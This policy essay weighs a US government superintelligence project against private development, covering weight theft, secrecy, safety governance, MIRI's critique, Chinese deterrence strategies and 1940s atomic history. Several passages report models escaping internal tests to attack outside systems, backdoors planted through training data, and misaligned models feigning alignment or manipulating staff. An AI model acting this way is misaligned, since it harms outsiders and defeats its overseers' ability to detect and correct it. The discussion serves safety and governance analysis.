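Some people think a government project would be safer because it would be slow. One participant in the discussion with Davidson and Hadshar gave the example of nuclear fusion. The field had many small projects in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after it concentrated its money on one very large type of reactor. Others replied that fusion had needed better magnets, materials and computers. The Manhattan Project is a poor counterexample to the idea that concentrating money slows progress, because almost nobody in the West had been spending money on an atomic bomb before it began.

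Davidson called the position reasonable but did not want bureaucracy that slowed everything equally. If paperwork delays safety experiments as much as it delays new models, the project will reach each dangerous threshold later but no better prepared. The extra time helps if outside researchers keep working on alignment, but many of them might by then be working for the project.

### Protecting the model weights

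Theft would make loss of control more likely, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards, run it without monitoring and use it to train a stronger one. The developer would also lose much of its lead, so it would have less time to be careful.

There is wide agreement that security at the AI companies is inadequate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (by the consultancy Gladstone AI) concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone's investigators about two flaws in the company's systems. One gave people access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers without detection. The researcher said that managers knew about both flaws for months and did not fix them. Staff at one laboratory, possibly also OpenAI, joked that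 they worked for "the leading Chinese AI lab". The sources are anonymous, and some had left their employers unhappily, so their accounts are better evidence of careless habits than of any particular theft.

More recent assessments are slightly better, but not reassuring. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and many disloyal employees. At level 5 it might withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable intelligence agencies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3. The Financial Times reported that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level (summarized in Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has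 studied both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" there. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security could not reliably stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers.

The companies could improve their security, but this would slow them down. Rosen says they would need to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. A company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the government should require AI companies to do more. A requirement that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage without a merger.

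Forethought thinks the model weights of a single project would be harder to steal, but cannot say whether theft would be less likely. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government expertise. It would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. A large project might even have more places to attack. Three companies with 100 employees each would have 300 people whom a spy could recruit, but a project that the government had expanded to beat China might have 1,000.

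The urn reader also made up some numbers to illustrate this. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's weights, but only a 33% chance against each of three companies because they must divide their efforts. The chance of at least one theft from the three companies is then 70% (1 − 0.67³). To be as secure together as the single project, the companies would each need a chance of theft below about 21%. With any similar figures, each company would still have to be much harder to rob than the single project.

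In reply, Davidson and Hadshar said that security only needs to be good enough. They expected the government could provide level 4 security, and perhaps level 5, to between two and five projects. The government may have enough money and expertise for that, but the best protection depends on specially designed buildings and hardware that take years to plan and obtain. If superintelligence is only a year or two away, the government might have time to build one such site but not five.

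Guarding a model's weights does not protect the ideas used to train it or stop others from copying its abilities. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that one expert could explain to another in ten minutes an idea that makes training ten times more efficient. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese companies allegedly extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation, which requires access only to the models' answers. A national project that never sold its best model would prevent distillation, but it would also leave the public without that model, which is one way a single project concentrates power.

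Sabotage could be worse than theft. A former Israeli cyber operative told Gladstone's investigators that the most dangerous outcome would be an American superintelligence with a Chinese or Russian backdoor in its weights. An attacker could plant the backdoor by tampering with the training data. If there were several developers, someone might notice that the corrupted model behaved differently from the others, but a single project would have no other models to compare it with.

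The government is better than any company at keeping secrets, but far from perfect. In 2015 it admitted that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people, including background checks for security clearances. Officials linked the hackers to China. In 2017, North Korean hackers disrupted computers around the world, including those of British hospitals, using an attack method that the NSA had developed and lost control of. A national AI project would rely on or produce these kinds of information.

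### Secrecy and safety research

Secrecy makes theft harder, but it also leaves fewer people to notice that a model is dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made this argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). If a small group trains AGI in secret, only the safety researchers inside the group can study it, and most of the world's alignment experts will not know it exists.

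For example, suppose that each researcher who examines a model has a 2% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. Twenty researchers inside a secret project would have about a one-in-three chance of finding it (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Two hundred researchers would have a 98% chance. The real difference could be larger, because colleagues on a secret project talk mostly to one another, tend to make the same assumptions, and have careers that depend on the project continuing.

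Publication also affects what other developers do. Davidson hoped that one laboratory's evidence of a model scheming against its developers would persuade all the others to check their own models for it. If a classified project found such evidence, foreign laboratories could repeat the mistake without warning.

A government could keep new training methods secret and still publish descriptions of how models misled their testers. A new training method would help a competitor a great deal, while a description of that kind mostly helps people protect themselves. Publishing still carries some risk, because a detailed paper on why a model deceives people might reveal how its developers trained it. Outside researchers who examine a model could also be spies, so the government could give cleared outside experts access to models at a secure site. Two hundred experts could be hard to clear quickly,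 but even fifty would raise the chance of finding the flaw in the example to 64%.

Private companies can be secretive too. Some hold back models for months, and *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that laboratories tried to identify employees who might be talking to the government. But someone who reveals a company's safety problem risks being fired or sued, while revealing a classified one risks prison.

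### Who has the better safety record?

The companies' recent record of controlling their models is poor. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, report that OpenAI revealed a few days later that its own models had carried it out. Models from Anthropic also escaped internal tests and broke into other companies' systems. The developers were testing these models because they knew the models might be dangerous, and the tests still harmed outsiders.

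These incidents support the case for government control only if the government would have been more careful. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. In 2007, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without realizing the warheads were on board. The warheads were missing for about 36 hours before anyone noticed.

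None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, partly because engineers designed the bombs to resist accidental detonation and improved them after accidents. The Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air in 1968, after one crashed in Greenland. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s without a reported reactor accident, largely because of strict training and engineering standards. The government can manage a dangerous technology well when it understands the technology and has decades to learn from mistakes. Developers do not yet understand how to control superintelligence, and they may not be able to try again if they fail.

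Officials can also ignore warnings when they have a schedule to keep. In January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather because its rubber seals might fail. NASA officials challenged the advice, the contractor's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA had no commercial rival in crewed spaceflight, so ending competition between American developers would not remove every pressure to take risks.

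The public also learned about the AI incidents faster. Jones's 1969 memo about Goldsboro became public only in 2013, while OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within days. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI's admission is not strong evidence that it would have come forward on its own. But Hugging Face was a private company and free to speak, while a military unit attacked by a classified project might not have been.

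The risk would depend heavily on who ran the project. Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar's note feared that President Trump would choose someone who didn't understand the dangers or care about them. A careful leader could make a single project safer than any competitive industry, but under a reckless one there would be no rival to show that more caution was possible. A merger would therefore widen the range of possible outcomes, even if it left the average risk the same.

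### Safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single government project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. Her report announces four priorities but sets out only three: the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, remain willing to abandon the race if the evidence looks bad, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. The plan for using an American advantage would have to be non-violent and let adversaries keep their sovereignty. She warns that such a plan may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

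She then proposes seven safety features, most of which borrow from organizations that already handle danger.

| Feature | How it would work | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report to leaders at regular intervals, after large increases in computing, and when a model shows a listed ability. Dissenters get a formal hearing. | CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence |
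| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run. | The cord that stops a Toyota production line |
| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts approve or reject training runs and uses of new models. | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks whether safety methods work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe. | Special inspectors general |
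| Geopolitics division | Analysts who do not build AI track China's progress and plan for crises. | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI. | A joint US-Soviet experiment on monitoring nuclear tests in 1988 |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work. | None |

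Under the pause protocols, a junior engineer who thought a model was trying to escape could order a halt through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the engineer would have to justify the decision to the audit and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would take over within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. A spy could abuse this power to delay the project, but only briefly, because longer pauses would need more senior approval.

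The board would also vote at fixed points in each model's development, such as before training, before internal use and before giving the model new permissions. To proceed, the technical team would need a supermajority of the board to accept a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model was safe enough. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the team would have to make that case even if nobody had found a specific danger.

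Some of these features have worked elsewhere. In its first year, for example, CRITIC cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But fast reporting helps only if the president listens. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding authority, but a president who could dismiss its members might replace anyone who voted to stop.

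Safety cases are a bigger problem, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing one for a model far more capable than today's. Designers of American nuclear reactors must show that a reactor would have a major core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that 12 current or former researchers at leading laboratories typically put the risk of losing control of superintelligence at between 10% and 80%. The sample is small and comes from one professional network, and the estimates are guesses. But even if they are ten times too high, the risk is far above what a nuclear regulator would accept.

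Hastings-Woodhouse therefore concludes that a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause until there were scientific breakthroughs. A pause would be good for safety, but Congress would probably have funded the project to win a race. A government that believed China was close behind would have a strong reason to weaken the rules just as they began to matter. *America's Superintelligence Project* contains a similar tension. It recommends that strategic, security and control officials jointly approve the riskiest training runs, but also warns that the project cannot afford to lose time to China.

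### MIRI's case against a national project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, does not think such safeguards would be enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the "off switch" scenario, countries build the ability to halt AI development together and eventually use it. In the "threat of sabotage" scenario, fear of attack keeps each country from developing AI too quickly.

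| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI's ratings are judgements by staff who already think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. The comparison is still informative, because MIRI rates the risk of losing control the same for a national project as for lightly regulated companies. It rates the project better on misuse, since fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but worse on war and tyranny.

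Its main reason for the high rating is speed. The project would probably use AI to automate AI research, causing an intelligence explosion too fast for its staff to follow closely. A misaligned model could pretend to be aligned, so the staff might not know they had built one. And because the project would aim to stay ahead of other countries, they would have little time to investigate an ambiguous warning.

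MIRI lists seven ways in which the project could fail. The United States might lose its lead, let terrorists get hold of dangerous AI, or provoke a war. The project might run out of computing power or reach the limits of current methods. It might build misaligned AI. It might fail to turn superintelligence into a decisive advantage, or its own leaders might use the technology to seize power. If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each failure, its chance of avoiding all seven would be about 48% (0.9⁷). Some of these failures would be much less serious than others. If current methods could not produce superintelligence at all, the project would waste a great deal of money but would not cause a loss of control.

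A supporter of a national project could accept all this and still argue that, if companies are going to build superintelligence anyway, a government project with a board, auditors and a pause button might be better than today's competition. MIRI answers that governments could instead prepare for a halt, and that most of the preparation would be useful whatever they decided later. Tracking chips, protecting weights and measuring other countries' progress would help the United States lead a race as well as stop one.

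MIRI does see one advantage in a national project: the government would have fewer developers to coordinate if it decided to stop AI development. The project's engineers could then work on the technology for enforcing a wider halt. Because most frontier AI development takes place in the United States, an American pause could stop much of it for a while, but a long pause would need other countries to join.

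## How might China and other rivals respond to an American project?

People who support a national project usually do so because they want the United States to beat China to superintelligence. China could respond by speeding up its own work, stealing American research, or trying to stop the American project. Using force to stop it could start a war between two nuclear powers.

### The Manhattan Trap

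Supporters of a race to superintelligence usually argue that the technology would be militarily decisive. They also assume that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if Chinese leaders held these beliefs too, without defending the beliefs themselves. Beijing would then see an American project close to success as the end of China's independence. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that believing superintelligence to be decisive gives rivals a reason to attack as well as a reason to race.

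China is safe from invasion today largely because the United States would not risk losing an American city to win a war. If superintelligence could disable China's missiles, China would lose that protection, so it would have to act before the system was finished. An all-out nuclear war would be as bad for China as losing the race. But its leaders might think that a limited attack, using hackers or conventional missiles, could destroy enough data centres and chip factories to erase the American lead without provoking a nuclear response. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The result is only weak evidence of what a government would do, because players in a game risk nothing real.

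Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to run the project without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. Washington might hide its progress, but it would struggle to disguise the project's power use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to be careful. Better security would not solve the problem, because keeping Chinese spies out would stop China from using American research to keep up, which would give it a stronger reason to attack.

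Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back, but only if the other does too. If it were a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, so a supporter of racing could accept the points above and still be right that the United States has to race because China will. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is for the United States, the second is for China, and higher is better.

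| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on China's compliance with an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

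The 11% depends heavily on the score of 0 for a country that holds back while its rival races. Katzke and Futerman themselves treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome for a state. If that outcome were scored at −50, Washington would need to be 86% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. A government that valued winning alone at more than 10 would race even if it were certain that China would not.

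In another example, Washington thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It therefore races, although losing control could mean human extinction. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, holding back would be the safer choice.

### Would Chinese leaders see a mortal threat?

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that whether China attacks would depend on what its leaders believe about AI, which may differ from what AI can do. In the same collection, James Fearon of Stanford University argues that AGI will not overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is right, falling behind would be much less dangerous for either country than the Manhattan Trap assumes, and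 neither would have a good reason to take extreme measures. But a frightened leader who disagreed could still order an attack.

Chinese leaders do not currently seem to expect a sudden defeat. CNAS found a messy, changing mix of approaches when it examined whether China was pursuing AGI. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

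A government that thinks this way has little reason to bomb data centres. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use. An attack would then destroy the research China hoped to copy. However, if Chinese leaders are calm only because they doubt superintelligence is near, a single American model could change their minds. They might then have a few months to decide how to respond to a danger they had not prepared for.

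Frightened leaders might also weigh the risks badly. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because an oil embargo was making it weaker every month, even though some of its commanders doubted it could win a long war. The Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project with spies and its own bomb programme rather than an attack. But it was fighting Germany alongside the United States at the time, so its restraint is not very reassuring.

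Russia might respond more dangerously than China because it has little hope of building superintelligence itself. Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that countries with weak AI industries might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting the leading country's work or stealing its models.

Americans are already considering what they would do if the positions were reversed. CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Chinese planners can read these recommendations and may assume that Washington would expect China to do the same.

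### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argued that countries could turn this danger into deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and because AI projects are easy to damage, no country would dare to try.

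This is also why the three opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. They argued that it would show the world that the United States wanted a monopoly. It could succeed only if China and Russia accepted either permanent inferiority or the risk that the Americans would lose control of the AI and get everyone killed. The three expected both countries to fight back instead.

A rival would probably begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as a hack that quietly spoiled a training run. According to Delaney, China might then secretly hire American criminals to cut a data centre's cables or damage its power supply. It could also assassinate leading researchers, or fire conventional missiles at data centres and the electricity grid. The most extreme step would be to use nuclear weapons, either against AI facilities or high above the United States, where the electromagnetic pulse could wreck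 electronics over a wide area. Starting with milder measures would show Washington where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate.

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) is somewhat misleading. Mutual assured destruction prevents nuclear attacks by threatening retaliation, whereas under MAIM a country strikes before its rival has done it any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that pursuing total dominance is the aggression and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. They also want governments to discuss their red lines, let others verify what they are building, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals panic.

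### Could sabotage keep the peace?

RAND published its critique the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). According to Mazarr, one of its objections was that the threat is not credible, because China would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the United States and could not do so without nuclear weapons. The United States would have the same difficulty in China.

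Developers could make data centres harder to attack by putting them underground or spreading a training run over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them would also take time and money that the project needs for research. This is a good answer for the next few years, but it would be weaker if developers learned to train superintelligence on scattered computers.

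China would also have to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what is running inside it. A new idea might make training ten times more efficient without any change visible from outside.

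Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. But a company could approach this point gradually. If AI did 70% of the company's research one month and 75% the next, Chinese leaders would have no obvious day on which to act. CNAS also expects this difficulty. It divides the rivalry into four phases, in which both countries pursue AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it, but warns that the phases might blur together if nobody can tell exactly when AGI has arrived.

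Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while an intelligence explosion could begin inside a building without any visible change. David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, fears that an intelligence explosion could be over within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it lasting months to years.

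It is also unclear why the threat would stop a determined government. As RAND's critics pointed out, abandoning a project leaves a government about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so the government might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still be useful, because a government that went ahead would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods.

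The most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Each country would be studying the other's AI work for signs of a breakthrough, with attack orders ready in case it found one. Critics at RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates this danger, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Rivals would indeed consider sabotage anyway, but deliberately leaving AI projects open to attack is a policy choice that makes an attack more tempting.

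Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to protect and disperse its facilities in case China breaks its promise. He argues that the Cold War never became open war because each side could survive a first strike and hit back. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put avoiding disaster ahead of either winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, as he expects. It would be much less reassuring to a country that saw its rival making a decade's progress in a year.

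Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, his estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of working. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one person's guesses, and the attacks might be nothing worse than hacking, but 17% is a high chance of a direct confrontation between nuclear powers.

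### Would a government project be more provocative than private companies?

Rivals could easily detect a national project. Satellites could spot an enormous guarded site and its power lines, and Congress would probably have to debate the budget. But the models would be secret, so rivals would struggle to tell how capable they were. AI companies now sell most of their best models, which lets Chinese engineers test them and judge how far ahead the Americans are, though Beijing still has to guess about the models that companies keep to themselves. If the US stopped releasing its best models altogether, Chinese analysts might assume the worst.

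One large site would also be easier to attack than a scattered industry. RAND's point about hundreds of targets would be much weaker, and Katzke and Futerman note that centralizing a project for security makes it more vulnerable to a single strike. An attack on a remote government compound might also seem less likely to start a war. A missile that hit a commercial data centre might disrupt hospitals and banks as well as a training run, which gives rivals a reason to hesitate. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should put data centres far from important civilian and military sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people.

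The same model would look more like a weapon to rivals if the US government controlled it. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that a private laboratory had developed. A national project would remove that doubt. Its supporters would also have to justify the expense to Congress, probably by talking about China and military power. Some Americans already talk this way. Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

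The distinction between public and private is already becoming less clear. The Pentagon buys models from several companies, and the June export-control letter showed how quickly officials can make a company withdraw one. A Chinese planner could reasonably assume that any American superintelligence would be at the president's disposal. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is evidence against this, but Beijing might not want to rely on a company refusing the government.

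With a national project, Washington could more credibly promise to limit AI development. A president who controlled all frontier development in the United States could agree to stop at a certain level of ability, order it, and let inspectors visit a few sites. No president can offer this now, because companies do not need permission to train a model. A national project could therefore make war less likely if the government used it to negotiate limits, but it would probably be more provocative than private development if the government used it to win the race to superintelligence.

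A promise not to use a finished superintelligence against China would be much harder to believe. Once the United States had a decisive lead, nobody could punish it for breaking its word, and a later president might not feel bound by the promise. Hendrycks and Khoja say American assurances would not comfort Russia, for example. Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI by training it so that it would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. But Beijing would have to verify that training, and an AI that stopped people from changing its values would be very dangerous if its developers got those values wrong.

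### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments began discussing some of these dangers in 2026. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. When Xi visited the White House in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting incidents. According to the White House, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, both leaders also accepted the term "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the Chinese one still uses "AI".

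A channel for Washington and Beijing to report AI incidents to each other could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked an American company. If they had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have thought the US government was responsible. A US official could have used the channel to explain, but when the developer is private, the official first has to hear about the accident from the company. The managers of a national project could tell the president immediately, though they might want to keep the accident secret.

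In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to the same report, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

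Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It says Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. Even if kept, the agreement Bessent described would not prevent either government from building superintelligence or from using it in a war that a human had ordered.

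Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the restrictions could strain an already fragile détente. The restrictions might also make China less confident of catching up, which would make an attack more likely if Katzke and Futerman are right that a rival with a good chance of winning is less likely to attack.

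The dialogue would be an obvious place for each government to explain which AI projects it would consider intolerable. The September texts say only that the two sides will exchange views on "risks and benefits". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

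## What did Washington do when it alone had the atomic bomb?

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, a weapon many people thought decisive, between August 1945, when it destroyed Hiroshima, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In that time the US shut its closest ally out of its atomic program and offered to give up the bomb on terms that the Soviet Union refused. It never used the bomb to impose a world order, although some prominent people thought it should.

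### How Britain lost its share

Britain started a serious bomb programme before the United States did, but it was short of resources during the war and moved its experts into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 required both countries' consent before either used the bomb on anyone else, and created a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. It also let the US president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war, because the Americans were paying for most of the work (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943).

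The atomic partnership between the United States and Britain soon broke down. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of attempts to govern the bomb, notes that Roosevelt and Churchill kept a wartime agreement on atomic cooperation secret from most policymakers, including Harry Truman. Truman learned of it as president and ignored it. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned exchanges with any other country about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The act made no exception for Britain, which built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

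Britain had contributed scientists and research, but it could not make the Americans keep their side of the bargain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the promise, so they could hardly honour it.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

At home, the main argument was over whether soldiers or civilians should control the bomb. The army had run the Manhattan Project and wanted to keep a large role. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against this, and Congress sided with them. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946) transferred the project's laboratories, factories and bombs to a commission of five civilians. The commission owned all the uranium and plutonium in the country that could fuel a bomb, and nobody else could make an atomic weapon without its permission.

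The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent, but could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the Act gave the president the most important decisions about weapons. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and the president could order the commission to hand bombs over to the armed forces. Civilian control came to mean control by the president alone. People often cite the Act as the legal basis for the president's authority over nuclear weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

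The scientists had also wanted openness, but they did not get it. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), a historian's timeline of that year, records that a Senate committee added strict secrecy rules to the bill in April. All information about making atomic weapons became "restricted data" unless the commission decided it was safe to publish, so a physicist's new idea could be secret as soon as she had it. Anyone who passed such information on to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

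### The offer to give up the bomb

Meanwhile, the State Department was working on a plan to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946 it set up a committee headed by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and the committee asked five consultants for a proposal. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of them. Their proposal became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

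*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would do all the dangerous work. It would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb fuel, and leave safer activities, such as medical research, to individual countries. Any dangerous plant that the authority did not run would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was peaceful, as they would under a treaty that only banned bombs.

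The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but other governments would notice and could seize the ones on their own. The plan therefore gave warning of an atomic attack, but it could not guarantee that none would happen.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American offer to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but gave private companies a larger role in mining and added punishments for countries that broke the rules. He announced his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different one.

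| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The authority controls dangerous plants and supervises mining | Countries keep them |
| Inspection | The authority inspects as part of its other work | The same, starting with a survey of uranium supplies | A UN committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
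| Punishment | Not specified | "Immediate, swift, and sure" | National laws, and sanctions if the Security Council agrees |
| Great-power veto | No change | No veto to protect violators | The veto still applies |
| American bombs | Given up late in the transition | Given up once the controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

Both American plans let the United States keep making bombs at first. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, said that if the arrangement broke down during the transition, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

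### Why the Soviet Union refused

That reassurance worried Moscow. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining chips were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviets to disclose both before the United States gave up anything important. The Americans could then have abandoned the agreement, kept their bombs and used what the inspectors had learned to choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

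Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. There may have been no order of steps that both countries could safely accept, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet programme to attack.

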